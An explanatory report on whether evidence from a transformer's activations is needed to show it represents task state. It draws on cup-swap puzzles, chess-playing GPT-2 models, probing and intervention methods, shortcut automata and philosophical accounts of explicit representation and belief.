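# Is probing a transformer's activations needed to show that a model represents the state of a task?

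## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Much of the text these models handle describes situations that change, such as a chess game, a recipe, or a computer program that keeps overwriting its variables. The *task state* is the set of facts at a given moment that determine what can correctly come next. In chess, it is mostly the position of every piece. Researchers disagree about what it takes to show that a model represents the task state. Some accept a long enough run of correct outputs, while others want to find the state in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an output.

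In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) discussed a children's story that people gave GPT-3 in 2020. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3's continuation stayed on topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, but it made no sense. Penny predicted that Jack would get a top, and Janet said again that she would get him one. Andreas asked whether such a model has only learned the surface statistics of text very well, or whether it contains some representation of the situation that the text describes. Newer models handle the story without trouble, but the question remains because we can't tell from a sensible continuation how the model produced it.

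### A coin under one of three cups

A much smaller text is enough to pose the problem:

*The coin is under cup B. Swap A and B. Swap B and C. Swap A and C. The coin is now under cup*

The right next word is "C". The first swap moves the coin from B to A, the second leaves it there, and the third moves it from A to C. For the coin, the task state is its current position, which is always A, B or C. Only the opening sentence states that position, and the first swap makes it out of date, so the answer has to be worked out from the swaps.

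A model could answer "C" here without tracking the coin, by repeating the last cup named before the final sentence. A rule of thumb that often gives the right output without tracking the full state is a *heuristic*, and repeating the last cup named soon fails. If all three swaps are equally likely, a single swap leaves the coin equally likely to be under any cup, because two of the swaps move it, one to each of the other cups, and the third leaves it where it is. A model that ignores the swaps and repeats the starting cup is therefore right a third of the time, however long the list.

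Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested a similar game. Of three people, one holds an apple, one a banana and one nothing, and they swap what is in their hands. A control program that ignored every swap scored between 0.29 and 0.40, close to the expected one third. GPT-3.5 scored 0.62 after one swap but 0.25 after three, which is no better than the control. GPT-4o scored at least 0.90 on lists of up to ten swaps.

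That rules out the simple heuristics for GPT-4o, but it doesn't strictly rule out a lookup table. With three starting cups and ten swaps there are 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 possible cup texts, which a large network could in principle store. With forty swaps there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to store. Whether or not a real model memorised such a table, the length of a test limits what its results can exclude.

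A model can keep track of the cup game by writing down the state as it goes. In *Statler*, Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 on a version with a ball. It did much better when it wrote down the arrangement after each swap than when it read all the swaps and then gave the final arrangement, and the gap grew with the number of swaps. The written state is in the text, where the model can look it up and anyone else can read it. GPT-4o seems to do something like this unprompted. On a related task in which people swap places in a line, Rezaee and colleagues found that its replies grew longer with the number of swaps (a correlation of 0.85) even when they had not asked for any reasoning. The difficult case for this report's question is a model that has to answer at once, without writing anything down first.

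Swaps are a popular test because they are general. Any rearrangement of any number of objects is a series of two-object swaps, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes, and with five or more objects, a large family of state-tracking problems can be converted into tracking rearrangements. Swaps are also still hard for models when the input is long. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models. All of them did well when each update gave a variable a new value, but when updates exchanged the values of two variables, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

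### What a transformer computes

Nearly all the models in this debate are *transformers*, and the argument over what is inside them needs a rough picture of the parts.

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given some tokens, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions. For the three words "Swap A and", if each is one token, that gives:

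$$\Pr(\text{Swap A and})=\Pr(\text{Swap})\times\Pr(\text{A}\mid\text{Swap})\times\Pr(\text{and}\mid\text{Swap A})$$

Training adjusts the model's *weights*, its permanent numbers, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described how GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. This objective does not explicitly require a model to track cups, boards or states, so if a model ends up tracking a coin, it does so because that helped it predict text. GPT-2 was unreliable at this kind of tracking, and OpenAI listed "world modeling failures" among its faults, such as writing about fires that burn under water.

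Inside, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of *layers*. A layer does two things. In *attention*, several components called heads look from the current token back over the earlier ones. Each head gives every position a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then adds a weighted sum of what it read there to the current token's vector. After attention, a *feed-forward* block works on each token's vector separately and adds its own result. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write layer *l* at token *i* as two additions:

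$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

People call this running total at each token the *residual stream* because every step adds to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

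A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations depend on the text, so a record of where this particular coin is now would have to be in the activations. That record could be in many places. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of GPT-2, from 12 layers with 768 numbers per token to 48 layers with 1,600. For a text of forty tokens, the residual stream alone has about 370,000 values in the smallest model.

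A *GPT-2-style model* is any transformer built this way, in which each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. It need not be large or trained on English. Several experiments in later sections use small models of this kind, trained from scratch on lists of game moves, with moves in place of words. The restriction to earlier tokens helps in looking for a state. The vector at the full stop after "Swap A and B" cannot contain anything about the later swaps, so it makes sense to ask whether that vector contains the coin's position at that point.

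Researchers have two main tools for investigating this question. A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict a chosen fact, such as which cup hides the coin, from another network's activations. A *linear* probe may only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little computing of its own. An *intervention* changes activations while the network runs, to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the cup text, one might overwrite whatever seems to encode "coin under A" after the first swap with "coin under B". The two remaining swaps should then lead to A. If the model now finishes with "A" instead of "C", that is evidence that it was using the overwritten activations. A later section covers the checks a probe's success needs before it counts for much.

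A transformer's design does not force it to follow the coin one swap at a time. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement: "swap A and B, then B and C" moves whatever was under A to C, whatever was under B to A, and whatever was under C to B. A network can therefore combine adjacent swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in the same way, reducing eight swaps to one rearrangement in three rounds. This always gives the right answer, but the network applies the rearrangement to the starting position only at the end, and until then it has no record of where the coin is. Someone who tests only final answers cannot tell this procedure from one that moves the coin swap by swap.

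In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts that move objects into, out of and between seven boxes, then end with an incomplete sentence about what one box contains. They trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the last token. Probes for the contents of the box in question reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes for the location of every mentioned object, regardless of the question, stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. The researchers concluded that the model does not keep track of all the boxes as it reads, but gathers the relevant information once the text names a box. They suspect that this is because the instructions name the objects they move. The swaps in a cup text never name the coin, so the result may not carry over.

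### Two senses of "needed"

Suppose a model finishes every cup text correctly, at every length anyone has tried. Do we still need to look at its activations before saying that it represents the coin's position? People use "need" in two ways, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

Internal evidence can be needed **as proof**. The claim is then true or false whether or not anyone has looked inside the model, and the worry is that right answers don't settle it, since a lookup table could also produce them on short lists. An X-ray is needed in this sense to show that a wrist is broken, though with enough swelling and a bad enough fall a doctor may feel sure without one. How much internal evidence adds is therefore a matter of degree. Right answers on longer lists, odd wordings and unfamiliar objects strengthen the behavioural case, and at some point internal evidence may only confirm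 it.

The model's internals can also be needed **by definition**, as part of what the claim means. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take three conditions from mainstream philosophical theories of representation. An activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, it influences the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the model can get the feature wrong. On this definition, a model that answers perfectly but has no such pattern does not represent the coin's position.

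Philosophers make the same distinction about belief. Belief is a richer notion than a record of where a coin is, but the same logic applies. *Representionalism*, as described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), is the view that having a mental state requires internal representations that play the right role. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of a dictionary, which carries information about the world. It seems doubtful that a dictionary knows anything, because belief requires an internal state of believing.

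*Interpretationism*, by contrast, ties having beliefs to being suitably interpretable as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a constitutive version, on which having a belief consists in being interpretable in this way, from a weaker one, on which the two merely always go together. If the constitutive version is right, and only behaviour makes a system interpretable, then a probe that finds nothing does not refute the claim that the system has the belief, because having it requires nothing beyond the right behaviour. A drawback is that thermometers may then count as having beliefs. Some interpretationists avoid this by adding background conditions, and a condition about the system's internals would be one way to make the activations relevant again.

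The two senses of "needed" are easy to confuse. Evidence from outside a model can support a claim about its internals, just as swelling is evidence of a broken bone. So one can consistently hold that "represents" refers to something in the activations and that good enough behaviour proves it is there, provided one has an argument that leads from the behaviour to the activations. Much of the dispute comes from leaving out that argument, or from answering a point about proof with a definition.

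Rezaee and colleagues define state tracking as "maintaining and updating an internal representation" of a system's condition, but they measure only answers. They conclude that the newer models can track state. Their results support this as a claim about answers, but their own definition also requires evidence that an internal representation produced those answers. GPT-4o tends to write out its work, which may provide part of that evidence, since the intermediate states would then be readable in its replies. The experiment provides no such evidence for a model that answers in one token.

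Some people credit a model with representing the state once its behaviour is good enough. Others wait until someone finds the state inside the model, usually hoping for an *explicit representation*, which is roughly an internal state that stands for a fact, can be read off simply, and is used by the rest of the computation. Millière and Buckner are closer to the second view. They argue for going beyond behaviour because inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence of the mechanism between them. That argument concerns proof, while their three conditions concern meaning, so their case relies on both senses. They also caution, against their own side, that a model's errors need not show that it lacks an ability, just as people often excuse human errors as lapses of memory or attention. A model that loses track of the coin after 30,000 tokens may have had its position exactly right for the first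 thousand.

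## What it means to represent a state explicitly

Three short programs can play the cup game equally well. Each one starts with the coin under cup B, reads ten swaps, and prints where the coin ends up.

The *variable program* keeps the coin's current cup in a single variable and changes it whenever a swap moves the coin.

The *list program* writes down each swap and does nothing else until someone asks where the coin is. Then it replays the list from the top, prints the answer, and discards its intermediate results.

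The *table program* has 59,049 rows, one for every possible list of ten swaps, where each swap is one of three kinds (3¹⁰). Its programmer worked out all the answers in advance. The program finds the row that matches the list and prints the cup written there. It is a small version of the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds conversations by looking up its replies.

No test on ten swaps can tell these programs apart by their answers. Most people would still say that the variable program holds the state explicitly, but would hesitate over the other two. The list program has the information it needs to find the coin, but nothing in it stands for the coin's position until someone asks. The table program contains the right answer, but it also contains the answers to 59,048 other lists, and nothing marks which answer applies to this coin until the program picks a row.

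### Older accounts of explicitness

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, describes two camps in a philosophical debate about explicit representation that began well before transformers. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a system represents something explicitly when a distinct physical symbol inside it encodes that thing. David Kirsh and Andy Clark focused more on access. For Kirsh, information is explicit if the system can access it in constant time, meaning time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

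The variable program passes both Kirsh's and Fodor's tests. The list program fails Kirsh's test, because replaying forty swaps takes four times as long as replaying ten. The table program has symbols, so it should pass Fodor's test, but whether it passes Kirsh's depends on when you start timing. Reading the answer from a row takes one step, but finding the row means going through all ten swaps.

Steiner objects that the access view doesn't distinguish information a system could produce from information it has now. On his definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure can be spread over many units and share them with other structures, as long as the overlap isn't total. This helps with neural networks, where there may be no single number that means "coin under A". Oddly, the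 definition makes the table explicit when it is written out in rows, but if a network memorised it, the same weights would store thousands of rows and Steiner wouldn't count any of them as explicit, even though the weights would still produce the answers. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

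*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains that Daniel Dennett classified representations differently. A representation is *explicit* if the system physically stores it and can interpret and use it. It is *implicit* if it follows logically from the explicit ones, and *tacit* if it is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator represents the rules of arithmetic only tacitly, because it adds correctly without consulting them, using circuits that its engineers designed to behave as the rules require. In the cup game, the variable program represents the coin's position explicitly and the list program represents it implicitly. Both represent the effect of a swap tacitly, since neither stores a statement of what swapping does.

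The difference between a rule and a state affects what researchers should look for inside a model. Dennett had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins (1986) replied in *Inexplicit Information* that a program can execute a rule like that without representing it. The same program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and consults it later. That record is the task state, and it doesn't include the tendency to move the queen early.

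Cummins also described information that exists only in a program's control flow. Suppose a fault-finding system checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power is fine, though it doesn't store that fact. Similarly, a cup program could have no variable for the coin's position and instead have three copies of its code, one for each cup. At each swap it would either jump to another copy or stay in the current one, so the running copy would indicate the coin's position. Cummins would call that inexplicit. But anyone who could see which line was running could tell where the coin was, and forcing a jump to another copy would change the answer just as moving the coin would. For a neural network it seems more useful to count this as explicit, because activations aren't divided into data and control.

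### A definition for neural networks

In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to turn this into conditions that an experimenter could check. They start with a world *W*, here the real game with its coin and cups. An observation function *α* turns the world into an input, here the written text. The network *f* turns the input into an output, the scores for the next word. They then split the network at some layer, so that *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁, where *f*₁ turns the text into activations and *f*₂ turns those activations into the output.

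The activations contain a world model if there is a space *M* of simplified states, a function *φ*₁ from the world to *M*, and a function *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In the cup game, *M* is the coin's position. One can find it by looking at the game directly, or by writing the game down, running the text through the first part of the network, and applying *g*. The equation requires both methods to give the same cup, at least approximately. "World model" here means a representation of the state alone. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, follow the more common usage, which also includes the rules by which states change.

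Both *φ*₁ and *g* have to be simple. Otherwise, *g* could be the replay step of the list program, and any network that kept a copy of its input would count as having a world model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the same worry about a network trained on the board game Othello. A powerful probe that learned the rules during its own training could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Researchers usually guard against this by making *g* linear.

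Li and colleagues add three further conditions. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. A linear probe can recover the locations of cities from language models' activations, but counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so it would take more work to show that the network contributed anything.

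The cup game is a better test in this respect. Suppose the input lists which of the three possible swaps happened at each step. After two or more random swaps, knowing any one of them leaves the coin equally likely to be under each cup. A linear probe can only add up the evidence from each swap separately, so one trained on the raw list does no better than guessing. If a linear probe succeeds on the activations, the network must have combined the swaps.

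A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output either. A network trained to label the sentiment of reviews will have sentiment somewhere inside, because it has to output it. Likewise, finding the coin's position in the activations at the last word of a cup text is unsurprising, since the model is about to print that position. The position after the fifth of ten swaps would be a better target, because the final answer doesn't reveal it unless you also know the last five swaps.

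Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. For example, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so it is only a partial world model. A world model that determined the whole output would be *causally complete*, but Li and colleagues think ChatGPT is unlikely to contain one. In general-purpose models they expect at most *local* world models, which hold only for some inputs. For example, a model might track coins in texts about cups but use no world model on other inputs.

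### Why perfect answers don't settle it

Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from perfect accuracy. They point out that one could easily write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. They also think the disputes in this field are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the test.

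Wanting to know how a system works is a strong reason to look inside it. The question of whether its ability carries over to new inputs is a weaker reason, because one can often test that directly. For example, giving the table program a list of eleven swaps shows that its ability does not carry over.

The formal definition also excludes lookup tables less clearly than it appears to. If the table program is built as a network with one unit per row, each list switches on exactly one of 59,049 units. A linear map can then read off the coin's position after the fifth swap, because it can give every unit its own weight for every cup. It cannot do this from the raw input or the final answer. An intervention that switches to a row whose list ends in the same five swaps, but had the coin elsewhere at the halfway point, also changes the answer as the new halfway position predicts. The table therefore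 seems to have a learned, emergent and causally relevant world model, which is the conclusion that the tic-tac-toe example was meant to avoid.

Whether it qualifies depends on what counts as simple. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even linear maps are powerful when there are enough dimensions, and they leave the class of allowed functions open. A map with 59,049 separate weights for each cup is linear but not simple in any interesting way. A practical check is to train the probe on half the rows and test it on the other half. It will perform at chance, because the test rows switch on units that were never on during training. A probe on the variable program would not have this problem.

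### Conditions from the philosophy of representation

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* collects five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. Some of them match the definition above almost exactly.

Two of them are also on Millière and Buckner's list. An internal state must *carry information* about what it represents, and it must *cause behaviour*, which is the causal condition again. The first is easy to meet, since it usually means only that the state makes the fact certain or more probable. The list program's list carries complete information about the coin, and so does the text on the page. Fodor added that one representation should lead to another as in *ordinary reasoning*. For example, a record of "coin under A" together with "swap A and B" should produce "coin under B".

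The structural condition is that relations between internal states mirror relations between the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. For the cups, a swap of A and B should exchange the internal states for A and B and leave the one for C alone. Some of the evidence offered for this condition is behavioural, drawn from a model's answers rather than its activations. One experiment gave GPT-3 small grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with examples of how to name the 1's location. After examples that used only some of the directions, GPT-3 could name the others.

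The last condition is *selection*. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and on this view the state represents them because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Li and colleagues have no such condition, and it would exclude a fact that a probe extracts from a very large vector by luck. It is hard to test, though, because one would have to know why the network ended up with the state.

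All five conditions are matters of degree. A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them to some extent, and according to the paper, language models meet them to a greater extent.

### Exact answers without step-by-step updates

So far the troublesome cases have been a table and a list, neither of which looks much like a trained network. A harder case comes from Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An *automaton*, for present purposes, is anything with a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

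$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here *q* is the state, *σ* is the input at each step, and *δ* is the rule. The cup game has three states and three inputs. A transformer that applied the equation to one input at a time, as the variable program does, would need about one layer per swap. A *shortcut* is a network that gets the same result with far fewer layers than there are steps.

Liu and colleagues proved that every automaton has a shortcut. The method of combining swaps in pairs, described earlier, always works, and the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata the number of layers needn't grow at all. The exceptions are automata whose state changes include what mathematicians call a non-solvable group of rearrangements, such as all the rearrangements of five objects. These automata need more layers for longer inputs, unless two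 classes of circuit that theorists believe to be different are the same.

Three cups are on the easy side, and the shortcut is short enough to write out. Number the cups A = 0, B = 1, C = 2. Every swap leaves one cup alone; call that cup *k*. The swap then sends a coin at *x* to 2*k* − *x*, counting round a clock with three hours. Swapping A and B leaves C alone, so a coin at B goes to 4 − 1 = 3, which is 0, cup A. Chaining *T* swaps together gives

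$$x_T = (-1)^T x_0 + 2\,(k_T - k_{T-1} + k_{T-2} - \dots) \pmod 3$$

In the three-swap text from the first section, the coin starts at 1, and the swaps leave cups C, A and B (2, 0 and 1) alone, in that order. The formula gives −1 + 2(1 − 0 + 2) = 5, which has remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the coin ends under cup C. A transformer can compute the alternating sum, up to a scaling factor, in one attention step. A feed-forward block can then take the remainder, though longer lists need a wider block.

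Before that last step, a linear probe could not find the coin's position. The activations hold only a total, and the totals that stand for C, such as −1, 2, 5 and 8, have totals for A and B between them. In Dennett's terms the position is implicit in the total. Kirsh would call it close to explicit, since taking a remainder is one operation however long the list was. On Steiner's definition, nothing yet has the function of carrying the position. Under Li and colleagues' definition with a linear *g*, that layer has no model of the position, but it could have a model of the total, because the researcher chooses *M*.

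The sum is right for every list, so it isn't a heuristic. A probe that fails to find the coin's state halfway through a text therefore doesn't show that the model is guessing from surface patterns.

To test whether networks learn to do this, Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 19 automata to output the state after every input in sequences of 100. The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton, including the rearrangements of five objects. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, since the models were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks learned the constructions in the paper's proofs, although some attention patterns in one task did match them.

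The errors are better evidence. One task was to track whether a switch was on or off. If a model flipped a single internal bit at each press, the number of presses wouldn't affect its accuracy. The trained transformers did worse on sequences whose number of presses was rare in training, and much worse on longer sequences. This is what one would expect if they counted all the presses and had learned which counts are even only for the counts that appeared in training. Recurrent networks, which are built to update a state one input at a time, remained perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write out the intermediate states. So in this case, behaviour outside the training range gave evidence about the mechanism without anyone examining the network's internals.

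### Three claims

"The model represents the task state" can therefore mean at least three things, and it helps to separate them before asking what evidence each one needs.

The weakest claim is that the *outputs track the state*, meaning that the model gives the answer that follows from the state for every input in a range that the claim must specify. All the cup programs satisfy this for ten swaps, and so does the alternating sum. Since the claim is about answers, testing answers is the right way to check it.

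A stronger claim is that the *state is decodable*, meaning that a simple probe trained on some texts can read the state from the activations on other texts, and couldn't read it from the input alone. This is true of the variable program after every swap. It isn't true of the list program until someone asks for the coin, or of the table program at the halfway point, because of the trouble with unseen rows. The claim is about activations, so correct answers can be evidence for it but can't prove it.

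The strongest claim is that the model uses the state, so that intervening on the decoded position changes its answer to match. A model represents a state explicitly only if the state is both decodable and used in this way.

"Uses" still needs a qualification, as Liu and colleagues' task shows. Their networks had to output the state after every input, so by the last layer the state is decodable at every position, and each output depends on it. But a network that computes a fresh sum at each step doesn't compute each state from the previous one. If we overwrite the coin's position after the fifth swap in the last layer, the fifth answer changes but the sixth doesn't. In the variable program, the same edit would carry through to the end of the game.

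## The argument that behaviour is enough

One can write the case for stopping at behaviour as four premises:

1. The model gives right answers about states that come from sequences it never saw in training.
2. There are too many such sequences for the model to have stored the answers.
3. So something inside the model must vary with the state.
4. Crediting the model with the state requires nothing more than that.

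If all four premises hold, the model represents the task state, and its behaviour is enough to show this. Premises 1 and 2 concern a particular model on a particular test, so test results can support or refute them. Premise 3 draws a conclusion about the model's internals from its behaviour. Premise 4 is about what "represents" should mean, which no experiment will settle.

### Asking a chess model about the board

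The record of a chess game lists the moves but not the position, just as the cup text lists the swaps but not the coin's new place. In 2020, Shawn Presser and Gwern Branwen were the first to *fine-tune* GPT-2 on such records, which means continuing its training on new text. They used a filter to remove illegal moves. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 774 million weights for 30,000 steps, mainly on 2.19 million games between players rated above 2,000, roughly expert level.

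The model wrote whole games that looked plausible. They averaged 67 moves, compared with 73 in one of the archives, and many began with named openings. But it also played illegal moves, which the paper puts at 10% in one place while giving a failure rate of 2–8% in another, without making clear what it counted. One of its example games is more informative than either figure. It follows a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for eight legal moves on each side. On move nine a white rook captures on e6, which neither white rook can reach, and on move thirteen Black's king captures Black's own bishop.

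That is what one would expect from a model that had memorised openings and couldn't work out the board once the sequence was new. Noever and colleagues themselves ask whether a Markov chain, which picks each move by how often it has followed the previous move or moves, could also string together enough moves to convince a casual observer. In *The Go Transformer* (2020), the same group had already noted that a small GPT-2 tends to memorise a game's format as much as generalise it. So this model gives premise 1 little support. Filtering out illegal moves doesn't help, because then the filter makes the moves legal.

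A much better case followed within months. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on up to 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, with every square a single token. An experimenter can therefore test whether the model tracks the board by stopping halfway through a move. For example, a prompt might contain the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by only "f1". White has a bishop on f1, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model's top prediction is g1, it has treated the piece as something other than a bishop. If it is g2, the model has failed to account for the pawn there.

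They asked this in 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game and reached by a sequence of moves that was not in the training data. They left out pawns, which have few options. In one version the starting square held the piece that the player actually moved next, and in another it held any piece that could legally move.

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether a model could locate the pieces. They trained further models on games in which some moves were preceded by a letter for the piece, such as "N" for a knight. The letter appeared before 15% of moves in the largest training set and 25% in the smaller ones. At test time they gave a model an ordinary game with no letters, added a single "N", and checked whether its next token was a square holding a knight that could move.

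| Games in training | Legal end square, piece the player moved | Legal end square, any movable piece | Correct location, piece type the player moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

A moved piece had about five legal end squares on average, so a random square would be legal about 8% of the time. The location question is easier than it looks because often only one square is correct, as with a king. Still, when several squares were correct, the best model's top guesses covered essentially all of them. These results came from next-token predictions alone, without probes or access to activations.

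The letters complicate that last point a little, because they gave the model labelled examples during training, just as a probe learns the names of the pieces from labelled examples. With 15,000 training games, the letters raised the model's rate of legal end squares from 74.0% to 88.4%, so the training that made the question possible also changed the model. This matters much less with 200,000 games, where the rate was 97.7% without letters and 97.0% with them.

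Premise 2 is well supported. With the moving piece already fixed, five choices at each of 51 moves give about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sequences, while 200,000 games of about 75 moves contain some 15 million positions. Real games often share opening moves, which is how the fine-tuned GPT-2 made its eight good moves, but after fifty moves a model can reproduce little from memory.

Premise 1 is less secure. When the question was about any movable piece, 8% of the best model's answers were still illegal. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains only moves that somebody had a reason to play. They may well be right. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, would add, as Millière and Buckner do, that poor performance doesn't show that an ability is missing. That is a fair point, but an argument that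 starts from accuracy can't treat inaccuracy as irrelevant. If every illegal move is dismissed as a lapse, the rate of legal moves no longer tests whether the model has the ability.

### Does anything inside have to vary with the state?

Suppose the model's answers are perfect. Write *h* for the moves so far, *s*(*h*) for the position they lead to, and *q* for a question, such as a starting square. Being right means that the model's output *M* depends on the moves only through the position:

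$$M(h,q)=a\big(s(h),q\big)$$

Here *a* is the correct answer. If two games lead to positions that call for different answers to *q*, the network must give different outputs, so its activations must differ by the last layer. Premise 3 is certainly true in that sense, but it is nearly trivial, because the two games are different texts and many of the network's activations would differ anyway. The list program from the previous section also satisfies the premise, since its list of swaps varies with the coin's position.

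A more interesting version of premise 3 would require an internal record that exists before anyone asks and depends on the position, not on the moves that led to it. A transformer can answer correctly without one, because its attention heads can go back to the earlier moves when the question arrives and compute what is needed. Tang and colleagues' experiments with boxes on CodeLlama suggest that something like this happens in a real model.

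Inferring a represented state from behaviour is safer for LSTMs, which Toshniwal and colleagues also trained. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers, with no way to look back at the text. Any information it keeps about the game so far must be in those numbers. If two positions call for different answers to the same question and the LSTM gets both right, the numbers must differ. The best LSTM completed 93.4% of moves legally, so its numbers must have held much of the board state.

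Even this doesn't show that the model represents a board, since the numbers might hold a copy of the moves. Premise 2 can help here, because a fixed memory can't store every history of unlimited length. It must eventually treat some histories alike, and its answers stay right only if the histories it merges lead to the same state. But that may happen only after a long history, since a memory of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has room for the exact order of about 7,700 swaps in the cup game. And a transformer never faces this limit while the whole text is in its context window.

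A model more sophisticated than a Markov chain could also do well without representing the board. Suppose the prompt is f3. The model can identify the piece there by finding the latest move that ends on f3, say g1f3, and then doing the same for g1. If no move ends on g1, the piece is the knight that started the game there. Attention is good at this kind of look-up. Knowing the piece narrows down where it can go, and avoiding squares that the player's own pieces recently moved to would rule out many of the remaining illegal choices.

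This procedure fails when White castles kingside. The notation records only the king's move, e1g1, so the rook reaches f1 without a recorded move ending there, and the look-up would report the bishop that started on f1. This error would be obvious in a test made only of castled rooks, but it might barely affect the results on ordinary positions. Since 2% to 8% of answers are illegal, errors like this could be present, and a later section covers tests designed to find them.

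A defender of premise 3 can reply that if someone keeps correcting the heuristics where they fail, the result will eventually be right about every position, and that such a procedure computes the state even if we call it a bag of heuristics. This is a good reply for the piece that the question is about, but even a perfectly corrected look-up finds one piece at a time, on request, and may never work out the rest of the board.

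The chess results weakly suggest that the models relied on old moves. A player who knows the current position can forget nearly all the moves that led to it. But when Toshniwal and colleagues limited each layer's attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the model trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9% legal end squares to 86.0%. This is some evidence against the idea that the model kept an up-to-date board and used only that. It isn't decisive, because the restriction also applied during training and might have made the board harder to learn.

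Cappelen and Dever give another answer to the objection about heuristics. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains the true rules of grammar but who usually produces sentences by shortcuts, using the rules only to correct the shortcuts when they go wrong. They hold that she is still following the rules, because the shortcuts are her way of doing so. They then move the rules out of her head, into a linguist who corrects her or into the habits of her community, and claim that nothing important has changed. On their view, anyone who examined only the shortcuts would misdescribe what she is doing.

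Cappelen and Dever's argument helps with the claim that the chess model follows the rules, but it does much less for the claim that the model represents the board. The training games obey the rules of chess, and training corrected the model's predictions against those games, so one might accept that it follows the rules even if its weights contain only shortcuts. The rule for bishops is the same in every game and can stay outside the model, but the position of a bishop in the current game is not in the training data, so the model must compute it from the moves.

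### Belief as a matter of interpretation

Premise 4 has a philosophical tradition behind it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the modern version of this tradition to Donald Davidson's 1973 programme of radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to work out what a person believes, wants and means from their behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* belongs to the same tradition. To take that stance is to predict what a system will do by asking what it ought to do given certain beliefs and goals. Dennett holds that having beliefs is little more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

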